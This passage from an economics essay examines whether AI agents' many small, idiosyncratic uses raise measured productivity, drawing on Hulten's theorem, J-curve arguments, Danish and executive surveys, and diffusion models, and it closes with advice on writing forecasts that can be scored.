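| Staff do more work for clients | $5,050 | 100 | $50.50 |
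| The firm cuts an hour of paid work | $5,000 | 99 | $50.51 |
| Staff take longer breaks | $5,000 | 100 | $50.00 |
| Somebody does an hour less housework | $5,000 | 100 | $50.00 |

Measured productivity rises by about 1% in the second and third rows and doesn't change in the last two. If the person who saved an hour of housework spends it on paid work, GDP and hours worked rise together, so productivity stays about the same.

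Shorter hours raise measured productivity only if they are recorded. The Bureau starts from the hours that employers say they paid for, subtracts paid leave and adds an estimate of off-the-clock work. A salaried bookkeeper who quietly goes home an hour early on Fridays probably changes none of these numbers. Better bookkeeping for the same fee is also hard to measure, because statisticians would have to notice the improvement and count it as extra output.

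Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked Danish workers what they did with the time that AI chatbots saved them. About 85% of users put it into other job tasks, about 30% spent more time on the same tasks, and fewer than 10% took extra breaks or leisure. People may be reluctant to admit to longer breaks, but most of the saved time doesn't seem to go to breaks or leisure. The other tasks don't necessarily add to output. For example, many of the teachers who reported new work because of chatbots were trying to detect homework that students had written with AI.

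### Adding up many small savings

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed how efficiency gains in different parts of an economy add up. Applied to tasks, Hulten's theorem says roughly this:

total gain ≈ sum of (each task's share of costs × proportional saving on that task)

In a hypothetical company, 500 employees each work 40 hours a week, and their time is the only cost. Arranging meetings, a typical showcase use for agents, takes each employee 48 minutes a week, or 2% of the company's costs. Each employee also spends four hours a week on a task that nobody else has, and each of these private tasks makes up 0.02% of costs. An agent saves 30% of the time spent arranging meetings but only 15% of the time spent on the private tasks.

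Showcase use: 2% × 30% = 0.6%

Private uses: 500 × 0.02% × 15% = 1.5%

Each private use adds only 0.003%, a two-hundredth of what the showcase use adds. Together, the private uses add two and a half times as much as the showcase, because private tasks take up 10% of everyone's time, compared with 2% for meetings. If only 100 employees had a private task, the private uses would add 0.3%, half as much as the showcase. The long-tail claim about work therefore depends on how much working time goes into tasks that few people share and how much of that time agents save. Neither number can be derived from Hulten's theorem.

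Real companies also pay for things like buildings and machines. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts workers' pay at 53% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since its records began in 1947. At that share, saving 1.5% of working time reduces total costs by only about 0.8%, although output per hour still rises by 1.5%. Two forecasts of AI's effect can therefore differ by nearly a factor of two just because one is for labour productivity and the other is for total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital combined.

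In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Daron Acemoglu added up AI's savings across a list of job tasks it could help with, using results from experiments with early chatbots. According to Humlum and Vestergaard, he predicted that AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over ten years. The forecast is weaker evidence about agents than about chatbots, because agents that finish whole jobs may save more time on each task. It also leaves out any private task that isn't on the list.

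### When the sum fails

Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, and it assumes that people can use saved time equally well elsewhere. That may not be true if the time comes in small pieces. In the example, each employee saves 36 minutes a week on a private task. If this comes as twelve gaps of three minutes, and it takes two minutes to get into any other work, only 12 minutes are usable, and the private uses add 0.5% instead of 1.5%. If the 14 minutes saved on meetings come in one piece, the showcase use still adds about 0.5%, so the private uses no longer add more than it does. Having the time split up matters less in jobs with a queue of similar work, such as a call centre, where staff can take the next call straight away.

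A bottleneck can also waste the savings. Suppose two people draft contracts and a lawyer approves 20 a week. With an agent, the drafters could write 30, but the lawyer still approves only 20, so the team finishes no more contracts than before unless the drafters can help with approvals. According to Johnston and colleagues, Demirer and colleagues found that later human steps like this can keep large savings on single tasks from fully reaching final output.

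Demirer and colleagues also found that AI raises productivity most when it can carry out several consecutive steps. If a job has six ten-minute steps, and a person needs eight minutes to check each unbroken run of steps the agent does, an agent that does the first three steps saves 30 − 8 = 22 minutes. One that does the first, third and fifth saves 30 − 24 = 6 minutes. This may favour some private uses, such as a choir's invoices, which an agent can handle from start to finish. An employee's private task is often one step in a process that other people control.

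In a field experiment, Dillon and colleagues gave workers an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. According to Johnston and colleagues, the workers saved a meaningful amount of time, mostly on email, but there was little sign that they did more tasks or different ones. We would expect this if the saved minutes were too scattered to reuse.

### General-purpose technologies

Hulten's sum can also be too low because it covers only savings on existing tasks, not what people invent once they have the technology. In 1995 Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined a general-purpose technology by three properties: many industries use it, it keeps improving, and it makes invention in those industries more productive. They called the last property "innovational complementarities".

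The electric motor is a standard example. A motor only turns a shaft, and manufacturers had to invent the machines and factories that made good use of it. Each of these inventions enlarged the market for motors, which gave motor makers more reason to improve them. Better motors then made further inventions worthwhile. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg pointed out that this process can be slow, because inventors on each side receive only part of the benefit they create for the other.

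The economic historian Paul David described how slowly electricity changed American factories in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and it took about two more decades to reach half. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. At first, many owners replaced only the engine with a large motor, which saved some fuel. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. Manufacturing productivity grew rapidly in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

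This history shows that weak productivity statistics in a technology's early years don't prove that it is useless. Agents may not follow the same path, though, since plenty of technologies with disappointing early results continued to disappoint.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argued in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that part of the early weakness in productivity growth is a measurement error. To use a general-purpose technology well, firms have to train people, redesign procedures and try things out. This work creates intangible capital, meaning capital with no building or machine to count. National accounts record the hours spent on the work but leave out most of the capital it creates.

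Suppose the bookkeeping firm spends 10 of its 100 weekly hours writing and testing instructions for an agent. It sells only $4,500 of work, so recorded output per hour drops from $50 to $45. If the instructions are worth $500 a week, the firm is really producing as much as before. A year later the instructions are finished, and the same 100 hours produce $5,500. Recorded productivity rises by 22%, which overstates the gain because some of that output is a return on the instructions, which were never recorded as capital. On a graph, the dip and the later rise look like a J.

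In simplified form, the error in measured growth of total factor productivity is

measured growth − true growth ≈ (c × growth of intangible capital) − (i × growth of intangible investment)

where c is the share of output that intangible capital contributes, and i is the value of new intangible investment as a share of output. Early on, investment grows fast and there is little capital. If i is 2% and investment grows by 50% a year, while c is 1% and the capital grows by 20%, measured growth is 0.2 − 1.0, or 0.8 percentage points too low. Later, investment may have levelled off. If c has reached 6% and the capital is still growing by 10%, measured growth is 0.6 points too high.

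There is some evidence of this pattern with AI. Goldschlag cites a study by McElheran and colleagues in which American manufacturers that adopted AI had lower labour productivity at first and stronger growth afterwards. Humlum and Vestergaard found that about 26% of the new AI-related tasks Danish workers described involved fitting chatbots into the workplace, which is the kind of investment the theory requires.

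However, the J-curve can easily become an excuse for weak statistics. A firm that spends 10 hours a week setting up a useless agent also has a dip in productivity, so the dip alone is not evidence that a rise will follow. Anyone who uses this explanation should be able to identify the intangible investment and say roughly when it should raise productivity.

### Whether private uses lead to larger changes

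Private uses of agents may resemble what early factory owners did when they installed a new motor without rearranging the factory. When an agent matches the choir's payments, the choir still sends the same invoices to the same members, and the most it can save is the time the job used to take. The treasurer's instructions may never spread to anyone else, like most of the household innovations in the British survey.

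Agents let people try out an idea with little effort, and a good idea can spread through a workplace. Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6% of Codex users use "skills", which are reusable instructions for complex jobs that people can pass on to others. This is promising, but we can't tell from it how many of these users got a skill from someone else, or whether any workplace reorganised as a result.

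The Danish survey suggests that employers affect whether chatbot users take on new tasks. Where the employer neither encouraged chatbots nor provided them or any training, 41% of workers had used one at work, and about 8% of those users had taken on entirely new tasks because of it. In workplaces with an active policy, the share of users who had done so was about 17%. Employers that encourage chatbots could differ in other ways, but a firm's size, age and other recorded characteristics explain only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within an occupation. The larger gains that the theory predicts therefore probably depend on people sharing how they use chatbots.

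### Pay and hours in Danish records

Humlum and Vestergaard also have the most detailed evidence on whether time savings affect pay and hours. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots should matter most, including accountants, teachers and software developers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours up to December 2024.

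Humlum and Vestergaard compared how workers' earnings changed after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They found no difference between chatbot users whose employers encouraged them and similar workers who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to. The encouraged users earned about 9% more, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT came out. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out an average effect of more than 2% on either earnings or hours. Among users, 97.7% said that chatbots had not affected their pay.

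The method can detect changes, since it found that users were more likely than non-users to have moved to a new occupation. By the end of 2024, users were also working more hours in their latest occupation than non-users, a difference of about 4% of a full-time job.

A finding of no effect on pay is weaker evidence against AI's usefulness than it sounds. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the study, estimated an average time saving of 3%. If employers had passed on half of that as higher pay, earnings would have risen by 1.5%, which is too small for the later study to rule out. It is harder to explain why people who reported saving over an hour a day, more than an eighth of an eight-hour day, also had no noticeable rise in pay. They may have overestimated the saving, or their employers may have kept the benefit.

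The records don't show which, because the researchers had company accounts only up to 2022. If workers produced 3% more for the same pay and hours, output per hour would have risen, but this study would not have detected it. The data also end before companies began selling agents widely, so they are evidence about chatbots.

### What firms report

More recent evidence on output comes from executives. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The responses were collected between November 2025 and January 2026, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. People Matters reports that 89% saw no effect of AI on their firm's labour productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% saw no effect on employment.

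If the remaining 11% of firms had each gained 5%, and firms were all the same size, the average gain would be 0.55% over three years, or less than 0.2% a year. But "no effect" probably includes effects too small for an executive to notice. A firm whose productivity rose by 1% because of hundreds of small uses would have trouble distinguishing that from the effect of a good sales year. Executives also have limited personal experience with AI, which they used for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

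Executives expect larger effects in future. Yotzov and colleagues found that, on average, they predict AI will raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%, over the next three years. These forecasts are consistent with each other, since 0.8% more output from 0.7% fewer people is about 1.5% more output per person. Employees at such firms, however, expect employment to rise by 0.5%.

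The Census Bureau's business survey found similar results for employment. Goldschlag reports that over 95% of firms said AI had not changed the number of people they employ, and the rest were split about equally between increases and decreases. Among firms that used AI to replace tasks, 71% said it had replaced only a small number. Goldschlag also warns that such answers will become less reliable over time, because once a firm has retrained its staff and reorganised around AI, its managers can no longer tell which change caused what.

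### American productivity growth in 2026

Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Output rose by 2.3% and hours worked by 0.2%.

| Period | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
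| 2023 | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

We can't learn much about agents from productivity growth, because we don't know what growth would have been without them. Growth is well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, but it was fastest in 2024, before most people had heard of agents. The Bureau lists technology, investment, management, the organisation of production and workers' skills and effort among the many influences on productivity. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) suggested three possible reasons why output had been growing faster than hours: efficiency gains, better use of existing staff and early effects of AI. The totals are consistent with all three.

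Spending on building AI systems makes the figures even harder to interpret. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter. A company that builds a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody finds its agents useful. But much of the equipment is imported, and GDP excludes imports. *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) finds that the effects of AI-related investment and AI-related imports on growth in the quarter roughly cancelled out.

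The effect of agents could also be smaller than the errors in the data. If one worker in ten used an agent to save an hour of a 40-hour week and turned all of it into output, productivity would rise by about 0.25%. The Bureau's latest annual update changed its growth figures for both 2024 and 2025 by 0.2 percentage points. Earlier in 2026, it raised average growth for the whole business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%, mainly because people had worked fewer hours than it first estimated. The 2.1% figure is also preliminary, because it uses the first estimate of third-quarter GDP growth, 3.4% at an annual rate. The government has since raised that estimate to 4.3% (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*).

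### The case for reading weak statistics as weak usefulness

When a survey of popular uses finds little value, people who believe in a long tail can say that it missed the other uses. Sceptics can reply that output per hour includes the effects of those uses too. If millions of workers each had several valuable private uses, businesses would produce more with the same hours, however strange or varied the uses were. Yet productivity is growing at its average rate since 1947, nine in ten executives have noticed no effect, and Danish workers who said they saved over an hour a day were neither paid more nor working less.

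Sceptics can also explain why users are so enthusiastic about AI when the statistics show little gain, since users may misjudge how much time it saves them. In a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. The tools they used are now well out of date, but the experiment is a good reason not to rely on people's own estimates of small savings. Defenders of AI usually reply that the time saved is scattered in small amounts, that improvements in quality go unrecorded, or that productivity follows a J-curve, dipping before it rises. These explanations are suspect because they could account for almost any disappointing number.

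This is a strong argument against very large gains at work so far. If agents had saved every worker 10% of their hours in the past year, and businesses had put that time to use, output per hour would have risen by about 11%. The argument is much weaker against moderate gains. If American GDP is about $30 trillion, a 0.25% rise in nonfarm business output is worth nearly $60 billion a year, yet it would be too small to pick out of the national figures. The best evidence on pay and hours is also two years old and concerns chatbots rather than agents. The argument doesn't apply to uses at home, where people could gain a great deal without any change in measured productivity.

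Data from inside companies could test the sceptics' case much better than national totals. A company with 200 similar branches could give agents to 100 of them, chosen at random, and compare output per hour in the two groups for a year or two. A J-curve would appear as an early dip in the branches with agents. If those branches became more productive than the others, the company could block the ten most common uses in half of them to find out how much of the gain came from the less common uses.

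## Forecasting how fast agents will spread

The effect of agents on a whole economy depends on how many people use them and how many tasks each person gives them. Forecasters explain the spread of a new technology in two main ways. People may copy others who already have it, or each person may wait until the benefits exceed the costs. The second explanation fits better when a use is unique to one person, because that person has nobody to copy.

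### Copying other people

Frank Bass published a model in 1969 that companies still use to forecast sales of new products:

new adopters per year = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who already have the product, and new adoption is measured as a share of the same group. p is the rate at which people adopt on their own, and q measures how strongly existing adopters influence the rest. With typical values of about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q, about 3% of eventual adopters buy the product in the first year. Once half of them have it, the rate is (0.03 + 0.19) × 0.5, or 11% a year. Growth then slows because fewer people remain, which gives the curve an S shape.

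People can copy either the decision to get an agent or a particular use of it. A choir's treasurer may get an agent because a colleague recommends it, but still has to work out how to make it match the choir's payments to its invoices. If nobody else uses an agent for this, q is zero for that use.

With the typical values, half of eventual adopters have adopted after 6.6 years, but if q is zero, it takes 23 years. The true difference for private uses is probably smaller, because people can copy parts of each other's methods even when their tasks differ.

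### Waiting until it pays

The economist Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, studied why American farmers switched to hybrid seed much earlier in some areas than in others. He fitted a logistic curve to each area:

share of corn land with hybrid seed = K ÷ (1 + e^(−(a + b × t)))

K is the ceiling, b is the speed of the change, t is time, and a sets when the change starts. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), Griliches attributes the differences between areas to how profitable the seed was in each.

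Hybrid corn also had something like a long tail. Breeders had to develop different hybrids for different growing conditions, and seed companies went first to areas with many potential customers. Agents may reach small markets without this delay, because a choir's treasurer can adapt one to the choir's needs without waiting for a company to do it.

In a logistic curve, adoption rises simply because time passes, so the curve is not strictly a model of costs and benefits. Griliches wrote in *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"* (1998) that he had not been entirely happy with this. In an appendix to his thesis, he had tried a model in which adoption depended directly on profitability, which rose as hybrid yields improved and seed became cheaper.

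Paul David applied a threshold model to the mechanical reaper. A reaper cost about the same on any farm but saved more wages on a large one. If it cost $20 a year and saved 50 cents of wages per acre, it would pay only on farms with at least 40 acres of grain. David estimated that the average Midwestern farm was about 21 acres below the threshold around 1850, and only about 5 acres below it a few years later.

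Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, found a surprisingly large number of small farms among the early buyers of mechanical reapers. Farmers could hire or share a reaper, so a farm didn't need enough grain to justify buying its own. People can also share the work of setting up an agent, but the instructions have to suit more than one person's task.

An S-shaped curve doesn't show which explanation is right. If most farms are medium-sized and the threshold falls steadily, adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, even if no farmer copies another. Looking at who adopts next is more informative. If people are copying, the next adopters should be friends and colleagues of existing users. If costs matter most, they should be the people with the most to gain, whether or not they know another user.

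### The threshold for one use

Suppose a weekly task takes 10 minutes by hand, and setting up an agent to do it takes 180 minutes. By the earlier formula for average time saved, the return over 26 weeks is

26 × (success rate × 10 − minutes of checking)

| Success rate | Checking per week | Return over 26 weeks | Return minus setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 minutes | 130 minutes | −50 minutes |
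| 95% | 3 minutes | 169 minutes | −11 minutes |
| 80% | 2 minutes | 156 minutes | −24 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes | 195 minutes | +15 minutes |

Higher success rates and easier checking together make the use worthwhile, though neither is enough on its own. A forecaster who tracked only success rates would miss the effect of easier checking.

The result also depends on how far ahead people look. Over a full year, even the agent with 80% success saves 260 minutes, well above the time it takes to set up. Someone who expects to leave the choir committee in the summer wouldn't save enough time to justify the setup.

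People may also have a good reason to wait even when a use would already save more time than it takes to set up. If a new version in 13 weeks will cut the setup to 60 minutes, a user who waits for it will save a net 13 × 7.5 − 60, or about 38 minutes, over the same half-year, compared with 15 minutes for setting it up now. Slow adoption can therefore be a sign that people expect agents to improve quickly.

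The calculation is less discouraging for someone with several small uses. Suppose 120 of the 180 minutes are spent connecting accounts and learning to write instructions, which the person does only once. With 80% success and 3 minutes of checking, one use saves 130 minutes but takes 180 to set up. Two uses save 260 minutes and take 240 to set up, and three save 390 and take 300. An agent can therefore be worth adopting for several private uses together even if none of them would justify the setup alone.

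### Sudden jumps and gradual growth

If many uses have similar setup times, a small improvement in agents can make all of them worthwhile at about the same time. The table compares two imaginary groups of weekly uses as the return rises from 130 to 195 minutes. Setup times are spread evenly from 160 to 180 minutes in one group and from 0 to 600 minutes in the other.

| Return over 26 weeks | Worthwhile uses, similar setup costs | Worthwhile uses, varied setup costs |
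|---|---|---|
| 130 minutes | 0% | 22% |
| 156 minutes | 0% | 26% |
| 169 minutes | 45% | 28% |
| 182 minutes | 100% | 30% |
| 195 minutes | 100% | 33% |

The same improvement produces a jump in one group and slow growth in the other. Private uses differ in how often they come up, how long they take and how much harm a mistake would do, so their thresholds probably vary widely. We therefore expect steadier growth from a long tail of uses than from one popular use. A jump is still possible if a single advance, such as an agent that can write its own instructions, makes almost every use easier to set up.

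The number of users can also grow at a different rate from the number of uses. Suppose everyone has ten possible uses for an agent, each with the same independent chance of being worthwhile, and people adopt an agent as soon as one use is worthwhile.

| Chance that a use is worthwhile | People with an agent | Uses per person with an agent | Total uses per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 1.1 | 20 |
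| 10% | 65% | 1.5 | 100 |
| 30% | 97% | 3.1 | 300 |

At first, most of the growth comes from new users. But between the second and third rows, total use triples while the number of users rises by only half, so a forecast that counted only users would miss most of that growth.

### Historical lags in intensity

Economists have found a similar gap between adopting a technology and using it heavily. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention, and adopted newer ones sooner. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization paper, covers 31 technologies and puts the average lag at 41 years.

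Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri separate late adoption from light use in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022). They fit one common curve to each technology, then move it sideways for countries that started late and down for countries that use the technology less. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018), over the past two centuries poor countries have caught up with rich ones in how soon they adopt technologies but have fallen further behind in how intensively they use them.

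Agents could reach most countries within months and still follow this pattern. Chat data shows a hint of it. Anthropic found that the 20 countries with the highest use of Claude per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use in February 2026, up from 45% in its previous report.

These historical lags are a poor guide to how long agents will take to spread, because a person can start using one without a new power station or railway. They are better evidence that a forecast needs separate figures for first use and intensity of use. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that technologies don't follow a logistic curve once the measure includes intensity. A curve that fits the number of agent users may therefore be wrong for the number of tasks they delegate.

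### Learning from one's own trials

If people have little to copy, they have to find out for themselves what an agent can do. Anthropic found that conversations by people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude, than those by newer users. The gap was about 3 points when comparing conversations within the same narrow tasks, and about 4 points after also controlling for the model, the country and the kind of use.

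This is some evidence that people learn through practice. But people who got poor results may have left before the comparison, and early users may have been more skilled from the start. The gain is also modest, since a success rate 4 points higher adds only about 10 minutes to the return on the weekly 10-minute task over 26 weeks. Experience would probably matter more if it also reduced checking or made the next use quicker to set up.

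### What the growth of Codex shows

Weekly Codex users grew fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026, doubling about every two months. In the early stage of a Bass model, growth this fast would require a q of about 3.9 a year, ten times the typical value. Either people copied each other unusually quickly or something else brought in users.

Codex was certainly becoming cheaper and easier to try. As user numbers rose, OpenAI launched desktop apps for it and opened it to people on the free plan, and the models improved. Each change could have pushed many people over their thresholds. Johnston and colleagues also found faster growth among people who weren't developers, which fits both explanations. These people may have learned from programmers, or the apps may have made Codex easy enough for them to use.

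The growth is also a poor guide to how many people will eventually use Codex. Fewer than 1% of active users with personal accounts were using it in June, and this early, adoption that will level off at 5% can look much like adoption that will level off at 50%.

People also gave Codex longer tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. The share who made a request that would take at least one hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

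A twelvefold rise at eight hours and a twofold rise at one hour can result from the same change. If the length of each user's longest request followed a log-normal distribution, a common pattern for durations, the median rose fourfold, from about 38 minutes to 2.5 hours. The eight-hour figure grew faster because almost nobody had reached that length at the start.

Users who make more requests have more chances to make a long one. If the mix of requests hadn't changed, users would have needed to make about 14 times as many requests to produce the rise at eight hours. More frequent use could explain part of the rise, but probably not all of it.

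This growth in task length is good evidence that people were becoming more ambitious, but weaker evidence that more uses had become worthwhile, because the figures measure what people requested, not whether Codex succeeded. The estimates also come from a small sample of individual users who let OpenAI train on their data.

### From 20% to 75% in a month

The best evidence for copying comes from inside OpenAI. In January 2026, its engineers already produced more than half of their AI text with Codex, while departments such as legal and recruiting hardly used it. Codex's share in those departments rose gradually to about 20% by early April, then jumped to about 75% within a month. Johnston and colleagues report that the change coincided with a company effort including training sessions and regular feedback.

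In logistic growth, the ratio of Codex's share to ChatGPT's share rises at a constant percentage rate. When Codex's share jumped from 20% to 75%, that ratio rose twelvefold in a month, from 0.25 to 3. If Codex's share was 2% in January, the previous twelvefold rise took about three months. People copying one another at a constant rate wouldn't produce this acceleration, but a training programme could.

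Johnston and colleagues argue that adoption depends on more than what the model can do, because people with the same model use it differently in different places. Codex now produces more than 90% of the AI text in almost all of OpenAI's departments, but only 1.9% for the average legal user at OpenAI's customers. OpenAI's lawyers can learn from colleagues who build the product, so copying is a plausible reason for the gap.

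But agents are also easier for OpenAI's staff to adopt, because they have no limits on how much AI they use and many of them know the models unusually well. Codex may also have become good enough for legal and recruiting work in April, regardless of the training staff received.

A jump in tokens can also exaggerate how much people's work changed. If a recruiter's chats produce 5,000 tokens a month and a single Codex job produces 15,000, Codex accounts for 75% of the recruiter's tokens that month. Codex's share of the department's tokens could therefore rise very quickly when people start trying it, even if they have found only one use for it.

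The evidence for copying is fairly strong, but it mostly concerns whether people use an agent at all, and it isn't clear whether they copied particular uses. The share of weekly Codex users who invoked a skill, a set of instructions that people can pass on, rose from 5.4% on March 1 to 26.6% on June 11. That figure includes built-in skills, such as image generation, so it doesn't measure sharing between people. Custom skills are more relevant, since people use them for tasks such as applying a team's writing standards or producing recurring reports. To measure copying, OpenAI could report how many people use a custom skill that someone else wrote, and how many then adapt it to a different task.

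To test whether training or copying matters more, a company could give the same agent to 40 similar teams, train 20 of them chosen at random, and let half of each group see other teams' instructions. Training alone would lead teams to find more new uses than seeing the instructions alone if training mattered more, and fewer if copying did.

### Near-daily use of AI

National surveys mostly measure the use of chatbots, but they show how quickly habits can change. Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports that in polls by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, the share of American adults who used AI on at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. In March, about half of adults had used AI in the past week, and Ipsos (2026) found that 16% of those users did so on six or seven days, which gives the 8%.

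The rise is too large to be sampling error in polls of about 2,000 people, but two points can't determine a curve. The table shows projections for another five months, using logistic curves with different ceilings.

| Assumed ceiling | Near-daily users in January 2027 |
|---|---|
| 25% of adults | 24% |
| 40% of adults | 31% |
| 100% of adults | 39% |
| No ceiling, same percentage growth | 45% |

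All four curves fit the March and August figures exactly. A forecaster needs other evidence to choose between them, such as how many people have a task that comes up every day.

Extrapolations from short series can change quickly as new data arrive. Anthropic projected that American states would reach roughly equal use of Claude per person in two to five years. After adding data from February 2026, it raised the estimate to five to nine years.

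Other measures grew much more slowly than near-daily use. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* found that 40.5% of workers used generative AI for their job in August 2026, compared with 40.7% in November 2025. The number of people who use AI at work can stay flat while existing users use it on more days. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) described a similar pattern in late 2025, when the share of Americans using AI at least once or twice a week hardly changed but people seemed to be using it more intensively.

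Gabriel Weinberg (yegg, 2026) estimates in *No, everyone is not using AI for everything* that about a third of Americans use AI actively, a third occasionally and a third never. He cites Microsoft data in which just over 30% of working-age people used AI for at least 90 minutes a month, up 3 percentage points since the end of 2025. But Edison Research's *Weekly Insights* (2026) found that the share of Americans who use chatbots weekly rose from 52% to 65% between February and May. These results differ partly because the sources count different things, but the differences are still a good reason not to base a forecast on a single series.

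### Checking firms' plans against what they did

Forecasters can also ask people what they intend to do. In its business survey, the Census Bureau asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. Allen reports that about 9% of firms expected to at the start of 2025, and that adoption at the end of June was in line with this.

That is a good result for a simple question, but it is only one forecast. Adoption was already growing steadily, from about 5.7% to 9.6% in the year to September 2025, and a straight line between those figures gives 8.7% for the end of June. Firms' plans would be more useful as forecasts if they repeatedly beat a trend line, especially when growth speeds up or slows down.

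An accurate overall forecast can also hide wrong predictions by individual firms. Suppose 6 of 100 firms use AI and another 3 plan to start. If those 3 change their minds and 3 others start instead, the forecast of 9% is still right, even though none of the firms that planned to start did so. The Census Bureau surveys the same firms several times a year, so it could check how many followed their own plans.

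At the end of 2025, about 18% of firms used AI, and over 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026. A fair check of that expectation has to use the survey's new wording, introduced in November 2025. A good forecast of 11% for December under the old question would have looked too low against the published 18%, mostly because the new question was broader.

Plans are likely to be less reliable for forecasting private uses. A firm can plan to buy software for its accounts department, but a person may not know that an agent could chase a refund until they try it.

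### Writing a forecast that can be scored

"Most people will soon use AI agents every day" is a poor forecast because people could argue indefinitely about whether it came true. Even for "more than 20% of Americans will use AI daily", the answer depends on the source.

| Source | What it measures | Date | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORC | Daily use for personal activities | November 2025 | 21% |
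| Pew Research Center | Daily use of chatbots | February 2026 | 24% |
| Epoch AI and Ipsos | Use on 6 or 7 days in the past week | March 2026 | 8% |
| Epoch AI and Ipsos | Use on at least 6 days a week | August 2026 | 19% |

The forecast came true in 2025 by the measure in NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) also puts daily use above 20%, but the forecast had still not come true by August in the Epoch AI polls. People who describe themselves as daily users may not have used AI on six of the past seven days.

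A forecast should name the unit, the population, the threshold, the source and the date. For example, a forecaster might consider everyone with a personal account who is active on ChatGPT or Codex in the 28 days to June 11, 2027, and give a 60% chance that, by OpenAI's count, at least 3% of them will have used Codex in that period. The forecaster should also say how the forecast will be judged if OpenAI doesn't publish the figure or merges the two products.

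Such changes are common. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes the start of a monthly survey in October, which would be a convenient source for forecasts. But the survey's highest answer is now "5 or more days", so forecasters can't use it to continue the series for six or seven days. When pollsters change a question, they could give the old wording to a random half of respondents for one wave, so forecasters can convert between the two.

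The Brier score is a common way to grade forecasts:

score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Under this rule, people get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect an average score of 0.21 by saying 70%. If they say 100% to sound confident, their expected score worsens to 0.30. One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so researchers should average many forecasts and compare them with simple alternatives, such as no change or a continuation of the trend.

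Forecasters should also give probabilities for several thresholds, such as 2%, 3%, 5% and 10%. With a single threshold, a near miss can look the same as a large error. Sampling error alone could also put a survey's estimate on either side of a 20% threshold if the survey covers 2,000 people and the true value is 19%.

The number of users isn't enough to test the long-tail claim, so forecasts should also include how many distinct uses each person has and how many people keep using the agent. Suppose two agents each gain 100 users in January, and each person uses their agent for one task. By June, 80 people still use agent A, each only for the task they started with. Only 40 people still use agent B, but each now uses it for four tasks. Agent A has kept twice as many users, but agent B has 160 active uses and agent A has 80.

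Researchers should count distinct uses in the same number of requests from each person. Otherwise, heavy users will seem to have more varied needs simply because they leave more data. Measures of retention should also allow for rare tasks, since a person who uses an agent only for their annual tax return will appear to have abandoned it between returns.

People who disagree about the long tail could use these measures to make opposing forecasts. Someone who thinks the value of agents is spread over many small uses should expect the number of distinct uses per continuing user to keep rising after the number of users levels off. Someone who thinks agents are mainly useful for programming should expect that number to grow little among people who don't write software.
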